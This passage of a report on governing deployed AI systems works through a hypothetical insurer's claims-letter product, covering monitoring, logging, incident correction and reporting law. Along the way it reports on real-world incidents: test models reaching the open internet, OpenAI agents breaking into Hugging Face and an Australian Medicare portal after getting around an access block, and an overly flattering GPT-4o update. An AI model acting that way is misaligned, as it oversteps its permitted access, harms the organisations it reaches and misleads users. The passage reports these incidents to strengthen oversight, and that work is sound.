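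> We tell the model in our prompt that it has no internet access. What happened when you used this test's settings and tried to reach an outside website from each machine the model can use?

An answer of "We haven't tried" would have been reason enough to wait, and a web page that loaded would have shown that the connection was open. The words "each machine" matter because Anthropic says the open connection was on machines the model could access during the exercise, so a check from only the model's starting point could have missed it. Checking each machine would probably take minutes, which is practical even in a test with a 48-hour deadline.

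The question will be riskier to skip if testers start allowing some internet access on purpose, because nobody can safely assume the setting when it varies from one test to the next. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported in August, citing an unnamed source, that Irregular had cut off access entirely until it had a new way to contain the models. But Irregular argues that some tests are unrealistic without the internet, because real attackers use it. It now plans to document each test's setup and assumptions and agree on them with the customer. This is close to a readback, though the published plan doesn't mention trying the connection.

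Related advice followed on 16 October 2026, when NIST and two US security agencies published voluntary practices, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The practices include a structured risk assessment before a test starts and a strict list of the network addresses an AI agent may reach. The agencies also tell organisations to expect that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the setup.

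The answer to the readback question also needs to be kept on record after the test. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, an opinion piece, proposes that every test run leave a dated record of the version of the environment, the model's safeguards and the network access actually in force. The customer could then demand to know whether its own past runs used a setup that later turned out to be faulty. The article also proposes requiring the tester to warn every customer whose runs used the faulty setup, even if the tester discovered the fault while working for someone else. Large laboratories may get that warning anyway, but a small customer probably needs the contract to require it.

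For the claims letters, the equivalent fact is which booklet the software reads. It is better to ask the integrator to draft a letter on the insurer's live system, open the booklet that the software retrieved for it, and read out the date on the cover. If asked only "Does the product use our current policy terms?", the integrator could say yes in good faith and be wrong.

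## Monitoring the system after the handoff

The checks at a handoff test the system as it stands that week. Later, the laboratory may release a new model version or an insurer may reprint a booklet, and faults too rare to show up in a 300-letter test will reach policyholders. Each party sees different signs of such faults, so it makes sense for each to monitor the signs it can see.

### Who can see what is going wrong

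A developer that hosts its own model can see patterns across its customers. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers cases ranging from a network of fake dating apps to systems for monitoring dissidents. The people behind them had no reason to report themselves, so the developer was probably best placed to notice the misuse.

When one firm holds enough records, it can also detect very rare events. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, far more than in its July search, and identified four cybersecurity evaluations in which models had reached the open internet. The same outside partner had built all four, which would be hard to notice by examining one test at a time.

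The insurer, unlike a laboratory, has the policies to check deadlines against. Its easiest way to find wrong deadlines is probably to look at the handlers' corrections. If the product saves both the draft and the letter that was sent, a short program can list every deadline that a handler changed.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* notes that some harms appear in nobody's records and come to light only if the people affected report them. An appeal that a policyholder never made is one example. Few of those affected may report anything, however. A participant in the NIST workshops warned that people ignore automated surveys or answer only when they are unhappy. An insurer can make reporting easier by citing in each letter the policy page that sets the appeal period and giving a number to call if the letter and the policy disagree. A consumer adviser with both documents could then find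 any discrepancy in a minute.

NIST's 2026 report on monitoring sorts the work into six categories. The table applies each category to the claims letters and shows who would probably notice a problem first.

| Category | A problem in the claims letters | Likely to notice first |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | More deadlines are wrong than last month | Insurer |
| Operational | Drafts arrive late, or logs go missing | Cloud company or integrator |
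| Human factors | Handlers approve drafts without reading them | Insurer |
| Security | Someone hides instructions to the model in a claim document | Integrator, or a laboratory that hosts the model |
| Compliance | Letters leave out wording that the law requires | Insurer |
| Large-scale impacts | Fewer policyholders appeal across the whole market | Regulators, researchers and consumer groups |

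Rao and colleagues also found that human factors took up a larger share of the workshop discussions than of the research literature, and security a smaller share. An insurer that wants a tested way to check whether its handlers really read the drafts may therefore find less help in the literature than it expects.

### What automated monitors miss

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's records of incidents between June 2020 and February 2024. People, including engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, and automated monitors caught the rest. In Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported only 13.7%.

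Part of the difference may disappear as the services mature, since about 46% of the generative AI services were still in development or preview. Many of the monitors were also adapted from tools for other kinds of software, according to the study. One monitor raises an alarm if more than 4% of calls to a service fail within an hour. A letter with the wrong deadline counts as a successful call, because the product returned a well-formed letter on time. Even a monitor that could recognise the error would not raise an alarm at one wrong letter in 10,000, because the 4% threshold is 400 times that rate.

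For the claims letters, the share of problems that only people notice is probably well above 38.3%. Most of the serious incidents in the study were slow performance or failed deployments, which machines detect fairly well. Only 14.5% involved invalid outputs, the kind closest to a badly drafted letter, and users often report these, according to the study. The database also omits incidents that neither people nor machines detected.

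The integrator can build a better monitor for a known fault by having software compare the deadline in every letter with the insurer's policy database. This is worth doing, but it finds only the faults that somebody thought to look for, and it will raise false alarms. If it wrongly flags 1% of correct letters, an insurer would get 20 false alarms a month and a true one about every five months, or roughly 100 false alarms for each real error. Checking 20 letters takes only an hour, but a member of staff who has dismissed 100 alarms in a row may dismiss the next one too.

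### How long a rare fault stays hidden

The chance that a fault occurs at least once in a batch of letters is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here p is the probability that any one letter has the fault and n is the number of letters. The chance that one letter is correct is 1 − p, and the chance that all of them are correct is (1 − p)ⁿ.

For a fault in one letter in 10,000, p is 0.0001. If an insurer sends 2,000 letters a month, the chance that the fault occurs in a given month is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 18%. Setting P to 95% and solving for n gives about 30,000 letters, which this insurer takes 15 months to send. It would learn of the fault in that time only if it compared every letter with the policy. If it checks 5% of its letters, or 100 a month, it needs about 25 years to check 30,000.

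Together, the fifty insurers can expect ten faulty letters a month. The table shows what they gain by combining their results. It includes the last column because one wrong letter looks like a slip, while three suggest a pattern.

| Who checks | Letters checked per month | Chance of finding a case in a month | Wait for a 95% chance of one case | Wait for a 95% chance of three cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
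| One insurer, 5% of letters | 100 | 1% | 25 years | 52 years |
| One insurer, every letter | 2,000 | 18% | 15 months | 31 months |
| Fifty insurers, 5% each | 5,000 | 39% | 6 months | 13 months |
| Fifty insurers, every letter | 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 9 days | 19 days |

The formula assumes that errors occur independently and at a steady rate, and that checkers notice every error in front of them. If they notice only 70%, the 15 months becomes about 21.

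Checking only the letters most likely to be wrong saves a great deal of work. Suppose every error falls in letters about 60-day policies, which make up 2% of the total, or 40 a month at each insurer. One in 200 of those letters is then wrong. An insurer that checks only those 40 waits the same 15 months as one that checks all 2,000, but the checking takes two hours a month instead of 100. However, the insurer must already suspect which type of letter contains the errors. And because it cannot find errors faster than it makes them, it can get the wait below 15 months only by pooling reports with other insurers.

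### Pooling reports, and what blocks it

Insurers could pool their results without sharing the letters. Each could send a monthly count of letters checked and errors found, broken down by error type and by model, prompt and booklet version. The number checked matters as much as the number of errors, because ten errors in 5,000 letters would be far more worrying than ten in 100,000.

Sorting errors by model version can also narrow down the cause. Suppose half the insurers have moved to a new version, both halves check the same number of letters, and nine of this month's ten errors come from the half that moved. If the version made no difference, that half would produce nine or more of the ten errors about 1% of the time. The integrator would therefore start its repair with the new version.

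Privacy is the most obvious of several obstacles to sharing monitoring data, because claims letters contain names, injuries and bank details. According to research cited by Rao and colleagues, activity logs may contain personal data that a firm cannot legally share without consent, and a supplier's privacy commitments to business customers may also block sharing. Removing names may not be enough, since timestamps and details of what someone did can still identify them. Monthly counts avoid most of this problem, although a small insurer with one unusual claim should probably report it in a broader category.

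Under a zero-retention contract, the host deletes each letter immediately, so it cannot search last year's letters for a fault discovered today. Insurers can still pool results if they keep their own copies, but the laboratory can no longer look for faults across customers. Laboratories have an interest in this trade-off. Anthropic (2026) reported in April that it had completed an internal study of how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. An insurer that values zero retention should expect some pressure to relax that term.

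Competition discourages honest reporting because an insurer that checks carefully will find more errors than a careless rival, so its figures will look worse. Participants in the NIST workshops complained that firms lack incentives to report incidents and that much of the relevant information is proprietary. An independent body could collect the counts and return only group totals. The integrator could collect them more cheaply, but it sells the product and might be slow to announce a fault.

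With an open-weight model, the laboratory may never receive any reports, because no central host sees the traffic. The integrator is then the furthest upstream party that can combine the insurers' reports. It could post confirmed faults on the model's public page, but nothing ensures that other firms using the same weights will look there.

Public incident databases are a weak substitute. Some accept reports from anyone, but each uses its own criteria, and a workshop participant said that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. A few wrong appeal dates are unlikely to make the news. Researchers could look for such problems if developers gave them access. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes a pilot with groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. But Anthropic chose the groups,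 and data on how people use a model would not show whether a deadline matched a policy.

### What to log and for how long

The AI Act's rules on logs and monitoring apply only to high-risk systems, so they probably do not cover the claims letters, but they are still a useful minimum. Article 12 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires that a system be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help the firms identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring, and let deployers monitor the system in use. For most systems, the article does not specify which fields to log.

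Article 19 requires the provider to keep these logs, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep them as part of the records they already maintain under financial services law. Each duty covers only the logs under that party's control. If a cloud company holds the logs, the provider and the deployer could each argue that the duty does not apply to them, so the contract should give one of them control.

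Article 72 also requires the provider, which in the insurers' case would be the integrator, to run a documented monitoring system. That system must actively collect and analyse performance data over the AI system's whole life, including, where relevant, data on its interactions with other AI systems. The data may come from deployers or elsewhere. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring a pool. The matching duty on deployers is looser, since Article 26 requires them to inform the provider "where relevant". An integrator that wants monthly counts from fifty insurers should therefore ask for them in the contract, even for a high-risk system.

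For each claims letter, a useful log would contain:

- the claim number, the date and time, and the versions of the model, prompt and booklet;
- the passages that the software retrieved, and the settings that control how much the drafts vary;
- the draft, the handler's changes and the letter as posted;
- which automatic checks ran, with their results, including "no problem found";
- any later complaint, appeal or correction.

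Changes to the system need a log as well. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* recommends keeping organisational records, such as design changes after deployment and approval routes, because investigators can use them to see whether a management decision contributed to an incident. For the insurers, that means recording who approved a new model version and who switched off a check.

At 50 kilobytes per letter, the logs for a year's 1.2 million letters would take up 60 gigabytes. That fits on an ordinary laptop, so storage costs are no reason to keep less. Privacy is a better reason, but deleting logs early makes patterns of faults harder to detect. An insurer that catches every faulty letter will see one about every five months, so its third case arrives, on average, ten months after its first. If it deletes logs after six months, it will usually have lost the first record before it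 recognises a pattern.

A reasonable compromise is to keep the full text for as long as a policyholder can still bring a claim, and to limit access to complaints and audit staff. After that, the insurer could keep only the versions, the type of policy and the results of the checks. Those would be enough to count errors, and they reveal much less about any individual.

### Eleven months without alerts at Anthropic

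Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) disclosed a monitoring failure that involved outside firms. Anthropic pays contractors to talk to its models and rate the answers through what it calls human feedback platforms. Outside vendors recruit and vet these contractors. Anthropic also runs classifiers, which are programs meant to block conversations that could help someone build a biological weapon.

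According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which quotes Anthropic's report, the contractor platforms had no bioweapon filters from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use turned off the blocking. It also turned off the logging of flagged conversations, so no alert reached a reviewer.

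Anthropic was responsible for the classifiers, the setting and the logs. The vendors were responsible for vetting the people, but not for screening what they typed. With the classifiers off, this vetting became the main barrier against misuse, and Anthropic found that many vendors had no screening that would stop even the less capable attackers it plans for. That was partly the vendors' weakness, but a firm hiring people to rate answers has little reason to screen for would-be weapons makers unless its customer asks. Only Anthropic could have known that the classifiers were off.

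The arrangement also departed from Anthropic's stated approach. In its October 2024 plans, Anthropic wrote that when a partner's work required looser safeguards, Anthropic would vet the partner to compensate. In a separate account of its safeguards, Anthropic says it manually vets users whose output the classifiers do not restrict. The contractors had unrestricted output without that vetting. Anthropic's previous risk report, from February 2026, missed the problem because it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

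Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that the missing logs recorded the classifiers' alerts. The conversations survived, so Anthropic could have another model, Claude Sonnet 5, screen them all. It flagged 1,197 as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from red-teaming exercises and 62 from other sources. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic could not have run these checks under a zero-retention contract, because it would not have kept the conversations.

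The result is reassuring, but it depends on how much Sonnet 5 missed. Reading a random sample of the unflagged conversations would help measure that, but it could not rule out rare harm. If staff read 3,000 and found nothing harmful, they could be 95% confident that the rate was below about one in 1,000. In 133 million exchanges, a rate just under that would still mean more than 100,000 harmful ones. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, but it has corrected its February rating from "very low" to "low" and says the discovery makes it more likely that other such gaps remain unknown.

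This account has had little outside scrutiny. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses a different part of the report and is based only on an internal copy. The Next Web reported in August that the trust overseeing Anthropic could demand an outside review but had not done so.

In April 2026, Anthropic learned of a second failure on the same platforms from an outsider's tip rather than from a monitor. A few contractors had obtained a key that gave them access to models beyond their assigned work. The access had been open for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

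Later in August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced controls to stop the company's employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker protections. The controls followed the incidents in cybersecurity tests, but they address a similar weakness, a setting that removes a safeguard without anyone noticing.

The red-teaming exercises could have exposed the contractor gap much earlier. They produced hundreds of conversations that should normally have set off an alert, but no alert arrived. Staff may have expected the filters to be off for that kind of work, so the missing alerts would not have seemed odd. To avoid that ambiguity, someone can deliberately test every route into the system by sending a request that must trigger an alert and checking that a reviewer receives the alert.

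The insurers can do the same with wrong deadlines. Each month, the head of quality could slip 20 altered letters into the batch that her staff check, and remove them before the batch is posted. If the staff report none of them, the check isn't working, even if the monthly figures look good. If they catch 14 of the 20, she can roughly estimate how many real errors they miss.

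## Correcting faults and reporting incidents

Suppose one insurer checks its recent letters against policies that allow 60 days to appeal. It has sent 20 letters about these policies in the two weeks since the integrator moved to a new model version, and three of the letters give only 30 days. Nobody knows the cause yet, and more letters are due in the morning. The order in which the firms act matters, because a hasty repair can erase the evidence of what went wrong.

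### From the first wrong letter to a working system

| Step | Who can act | For the wrong deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Contain | Insurer for its own letters; integrator for all fifty insurers | Hold the affected letters or use templates |
| Preserve evidence | Whoever holds each record | Copy the letters, prompt, booklet, retrieved passages, settings and version names |
| Tell the other parties | Whoever finds the fault | Insurer tells the integrator, which tells the other 49 insurers and the laboratory |
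| Find the layer at fault | Usually the integrator | Rerun affected claims, changing one layer at a time |
| Fix | Insurer for booklets; integrator for its prompt and search software; laboratory for weights | Choose the quickest safe repair |
| Retest | Integrator, then the insurer on its own claims | Repeat the failed cases and the older tests |
| Restore | Insurer | Restart with a small batch and check every letter |

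The insurer should hold back only the letters that the fault might affect. If it is sure that the fault affects only letters about 60-day policies, it can hold back those, about 40 a month, and keep sending the other 1,960. Otherwise, it should hold back all of them.

The insurer should also correct the three policyholders' appeal dates straight away, because repairing the system later will not change the letters they already have.

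Switching the system off leaves the evidence intact, but editing the prompt may destroy evidence if the new text overwrites the old. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, a provider investigating a serious incident must tell the authorities before altering a high-risk system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. The claims-letter product is probably not high-risk, but copying everything before editing anything is still worthwhile because it takes little effort. The firms should also suspend any automatic deletion of logs.

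A firm's existing emergency procedure may not cover some faults in an AI system. Legal 500 points out that an AI system can give customers materially wrong information without causing a reportable data breach. It advises firms to decide in advance when to refer such a problem to lawyers and when to suspend the system, and then to rehearse the procedure.

The first notice to the other firms can be short. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* proposes that reporters mark each fact as known, estimated or unknown. On the first day, the insurer could write:

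> Since the model change, we have sent 20 letters about 60-day policies, and 3 of them gave 30 days to appeal. We estimate that about one in seven such letters may be wrong at any insurer using the new version. We don't know the cause or whether other letters contain errors. We have stopped sending these letters and kept copies of everything.

Records can narrow the search for the cause, and an experiment can then test the suspects. Suppose the booklet is the one described earlier, with a general 30-day period on page 2 and the 60-day exception on page 9. The integrator reruns 200 closed claims and changes one thing each time:

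| Model version | Prompt | Booklet | Wrong deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | Asks for brevity | Original | 30 of 200 |
| Old | Asks for brevity | Original | 0 of 200 |
| New | No request for brevity | Original | 1 of 200 |
| New | Asks for brevity | Both periods on one page | 2 of 200 |

Most of the errors occur only when all three factors are present, so no single layer is at fault. Any one of the three changes would prevent most of them, and the firms can choose among the changes based on speed and side effects without first deciding who is to blame.

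If the integrator retests the system on 200 letters and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. The insurer should therefore keep checking all 40 of these letters each month for a while. The integrator should also repeat its older tests, such as the one for burst pipes, because a prompt change that fixes one kind of letter can cause errors in another.

Incidents are easy to close too early. The European Commission's draft reporting template has a field for an incident's end date, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* notes that this could mean the day the system was fixed or the day the harm stopped. For the insurer, the later date is better because the incident isn't over until every affected policyholder has a corrected letter and a fair chance to appeal.

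### Choosing among the corrections

The speeds in this table are rough estimates for the claims letters, and they leave out the time needed to find the fault.

| Correction | Who can make it | Speed | Reach | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the booklet | Insurer | Hours | One insurer | None for other insurers |
| Change the prompt | Each firm, for its own instructions | Hours | All fifty, if the integrator's prompt is shared | May alter letters that were right |
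| Add a filter that blocks suspect drafts | Integrator, host or laboratory | Hours to days | Everyone behind the filter | Blocks some correct letters |
| Roll back to the old model version | Integrator, while the old version is available | Hours to days | All fifty | Restores old faults and loses improvements |
| Retrain the model | Laboratory, or integrator for its own tuning | Weeks to months | Every customer that moves to the new version | May change unrelated behaviour |
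| Withdraw the system | Integrator for the product; laboratory for a hosted model | Minutes to days | Every user | Leaves users without the system |

*From Crisis to Control* (Neilon, 2024) describes five measures for developers: blocking particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, disabling features, restricting uses and shutting the model down. Most suit deliberate misuse better than wrong deadlines. Limiting requests, for example, would slow the faulty letters without stopping them. Disabling a feature is more useful, since the integrator could switch off drafting only for 60-day policies.

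OpenAI's response to a faulty GPT-4o update in April 2025 shows several of these corrections in sequence. The update, which reached all ChatGPT users by 25 April, made the model excessively flattering and agreeable. According to OpenAI's account the following month, the company changed the system prompt late on 27 April to reduce the problem and began a full rollback the next day, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

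OpenAI's tests before release had looked good, and trial users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. OpenAI then restored the earlier model, but people had already read the updated model's advice.

### Changes that nobody asked for

ChatGPT's users received that update without choosing it. A business that uses a model through a programming interface can often avoid this by pinning a version, which means setting its software to call one fixed set of weights. OpenAI has offered dated model names such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06 alongside a general name that it could point to a newer version.

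Pinning a model version fixes only the weights. The host can still change a filter, or an insurer can reprint a booklet, without the version name changing. The pinned version also keeps its known faults, and the laboratory eventually retires it. In 2025, Anthropic committed in its documentation to giving at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. That is enough time for an integrator if its tests are ready, but tight if it has to write them first.

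A workable procedure for the integrator is:

1. Pin the version and write its exact name in every log entry.
2. When a notice of change arrives, save it and start testing at once.
3. Run the old and new versions on the same closed claims, with the current prompt and booklets.
4. Let a named person accept or reject the new version in writing, with the results attached.
5. Move a few insurers first, and keep the old version available for as long as the laboratory allows.

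Testing both versions on the same claims makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the two versions agree on most of 400 claims, but the new version alone is wrong on 18 and the old version alone is wrong on six. If the versions were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the wrong one on any of those 24 claims, and the new version would be wrong on 18 or more of them only about 1% of the time. The integrator should therefore reject the new version or look for a prompt that corrects it.

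Sometimes the integrator can't reject a new version because the old one is about to be withdrawn. It then has to choose between a worse model, another laboratory's model and the templates. Legal 500 advises customers to keep change notices together with the decisions they led to, which would help show later why the integrator accepted a version it didn't like.

The firms can also agree on the rules for a change before it comes up. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI-enabled medical devices do this through a predetermined change control plan. Its guidance of December 2024 recommends that the plan describe the planned changes, set out a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan with the device, the maker can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

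A plan for the claims letters could allow the integrator to adopt a newer version from the same laboratory after ten days' notice, if the new version makes no more than two deadline errors on 400 agreed claims. A different laboratory's model, or a new use such as refusing claims, would still need the insurers' consent. The comparison with medical devices is imperfect because a device maker usually controls its own updates, whereas the integrator can promise to test the laboratory's next model but not that it will pass.

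### Who must report, and how soon

Some faults also have to go to a regulator. The main deadlines differ in length and in which firm they bind.

| Rule | Who must act | What triggers it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 20 | Provider of a high-risk system | The system doesn't comply with the Act | Correct, disable, withdraw or recall it immediately, and tell deployers; if it presents a risk, also tell the authorities immediately |
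| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | A "serious incident" | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement; 10 days for a death; 15 days otherwise |
| EU code of practice | Developer of a model with systemic risk | A serious incident involving the model | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developer | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
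| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developer | A "critical safety incident", as in California | 72 hours, as the governor's office announced at signing |

The code's five-day limit applies to serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of model weights. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, developers must also send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

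Article 26 also requires deployers that identify a serious incident to immediately tell the provider and then the authorities. A delay by the deployer could leave the provider less time to report, because the 15 days in Article 73 run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. On one reading, an insurer that took ten days to pass on a complaint would leave the integrator only five. But Article 73 also lets the provider file an incomplete report and complete it later, so the integrator can report before it knows the cause.

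Article 73 applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The July amendments postponed the main high-risk obligations, but *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which goes through those amendments one by one, lists no separate change to Article 73. Because the article applies only to high-risk systems, it probably has little practical effect until the rules for those systems apply. A provider with a serious incident before then should still take legal advice.

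The recipient of the report can also depend on who developed the underlying model. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also developed the model, and receives the serious incident reports about them. A national authority would normally handle a high-risk product that an integrator built on another company's model.

### What the definitions leave out

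The AI Act counts an event as a serious incident only if it leads to a listed harm: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A policyholder's loss of a $4,000 appeal would probably fit none of these, even if the product were high-risk.

California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrower in most respects. It covers death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by tampering with or theft of its weights, as well as harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. Such deception is reportable before anyone is hurt. New York has adopted the same definition, replacing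 one that required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

| Event | EU: serious incident in a high-risk system? | California: critical safety incident? |
|---|---|---|
| A letter shortens an appeal period | Probably not | No |
| A handler catches a dangerous error in time | No | No |
| A hospital's AI system contributes to a patient's death | Yes, if the system is high-risk | Usually not |
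| A model deceives its developer, with no harm yet | Probably not | Yes, if catastrophic risk rises materially |
| An agent copies non-public government files, with no injury | Unclear; depends on the system and the harm | Probably not |

Near misses can reveal a hazard before it hurts anyone. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* reports that mature high-risk industries collect them systematically, but that AI has no comparable, widely used system. The insurers could begin by collecting the wrong deadlines that their handlers correct before posting.

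Small harms can also add up even if none of them qualifies as a reportable incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* leaves open whether repeats of the same failure count as one incident or many. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) object that the Commission's draft guidelines for Article 73 assume a single system and a single occurrence. They mention that pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market reacted to one another and raised prices without explicit coordination. The hospital programs described earlier, which pass risk scores to one another, could cause a similar problem.

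The European Commission invited comments on its draft guidance on serious incidents until 7 November 2025, three months after the AI Act's deadline for the guidance (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*). According to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, the draft counts misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and downtime as possible malfunctions. But a malfunction is a serious incident only if it causes a listed harm, and DLA Piper (2025) observes that the Act leaves many terms in that definition vague or undefined.

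Even specialists find it hard to tell which incidents must be reported. Hennis (2026), writing for a training company in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, says the AI Act may not have required a report that OpenAI filed. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the website where developers share models. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers that incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be. Regulators can also ask about incidents themselves. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported in November that the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

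### The Medicare portal case

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending, and when the website blocked its access to some information, the agent found a way around the block.

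The damage appears to have been small. *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, in the Australian Computer Society's magazine *Information Age*, quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the agent accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The delay in telling anyone caused most of the anger.

| Date in 2026, Australian time | What happened | Days since the breach |
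|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |
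| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |
| 6 October | OpenAI apologises at a parliamentary hearing | 109 |
| 10 November | The government accepts a review's recommendations | 144 |

Monitoring failed at both OpenAI and Services Australia for the first 54 days. OpenAI found the breach only when it searched back through billions of runs after the Hugging Face incident. Services Australia apparently had not noticed it at all. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that the government's investigation would also examine why its own systems had missed the breach. At the October hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without his company's email.

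The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI already knew. Kwon said the company wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. But Services Australia could have started protecting itself as soon as it knew that someone could get in, and the portal stayed open while OpenAI gathered more facts. If a 15-day limit had applied from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to give notice by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. A 72-hour limit would have required notice by 15 August.

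The email's content was fairly good. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, based on documents tabled in parliament on 23 November, quotes the email's account of how the model made the server carry out instructions and which files the model had read. OpenAI also offered a briefing and evidence. But it sent the email to an inbox meant for security tips from the public, where it waited almost 36 hours for the daily check. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports Kwon's explanation that staff had treated the matter as technical and looked for technical contacts.

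The government was also slow to pass on the news. Services Australia rated the incident's impact "low", which may have been right with regard to the data. But an AI agent had just broken into a government website, apparently for the first time in Australia, and the agency had not told the AI Safety Institute. The agency's head of cybersecurity said it could do so the following week. A minister's adviser had to point out that people would ask when the institute had heard. An incident procedure should therefore cover who needs to learn from an event as well as how much damage it did.

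OpenAI says it now notifies affected parties immediately, even when it doesn't fully understand what happened. It told the New South Wales government about a later hack within 48 hours, according to KBC. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. By the October hearing, it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of similar incidents.

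Australian law didn't require OpenAI to give notice. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that giving notice was at their discretion, and that they would welcome a legal duty. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require AI companies to report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that nobody intended. According to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a repost of a news report, the reporting deadline is undecided, and companies that report on time should get some protection from penalties. That protection could encourage early reports, provided it doesn't also cover a failure to repair the fault.

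### How outsiders report flaws

OpenAI used a channel that Services Australia had built for outsiders who find weaknesses in its systems. AI companies need similar channels for people who find faults in theirs. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* examined the public safety frameworks of 11 developers and found that six described channels for reporting problems. Eight clearly mentioned bug bounties, which are payments for finding security weaknesses. The companies may do more than these documents describe.

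A bug bounty may not help someone who finds that an AI system gives a wrong deadline, because the error is not a security breach. Longpre and colleagues, in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), argue that outside researchers need a way to report flaws of all kinds in general-purpose AI. They propose a standard report form, rules of conduct for researchers, and developer-run disclosure programmes that cover more than security and protect good-faith researchers from legal action. They also want shared infrastructure to send each report to every company the flaw may affect.

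Their approach follows coordinated disclosure in computer security, where the person who finds a flaw tells the supplier privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes. Sharing reports matters more in AI because many products use the same model, and a trick that defeats one company's model often works on another's. But sharing reports more widely also makes it more likely that someone will leak the method before every company has repaired its product. Broad reporting programmes could also attract many trivial or irreproducible complaints, which somebody has to sort.

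In the insurers' case, the outsider might be a consumer adviser who sees letters from several insurers and notices the same wrong deadline in each. She has no reason to know that one integrator supplied all of these insurers. If every letter gave a product name and an address for reporting errors, she could write to the integrator, which could then check for the fault at all fifty insurers.

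## What a system can and cannot say about its own history

An integrator looking for the cause of the wrong deadlines can also ask the system that drafted the letters. The reply will sound fluent whether or not it is true, so the integrator should first consider what information the system could have had.

### Four questions and their possible sources

A model's answer can draw on its weights and on its current prompt, which includes the system prompt, the conversation so far and any documents the software has added. Stored memory and logs can affect the answer only if the software copies them into the prompt.

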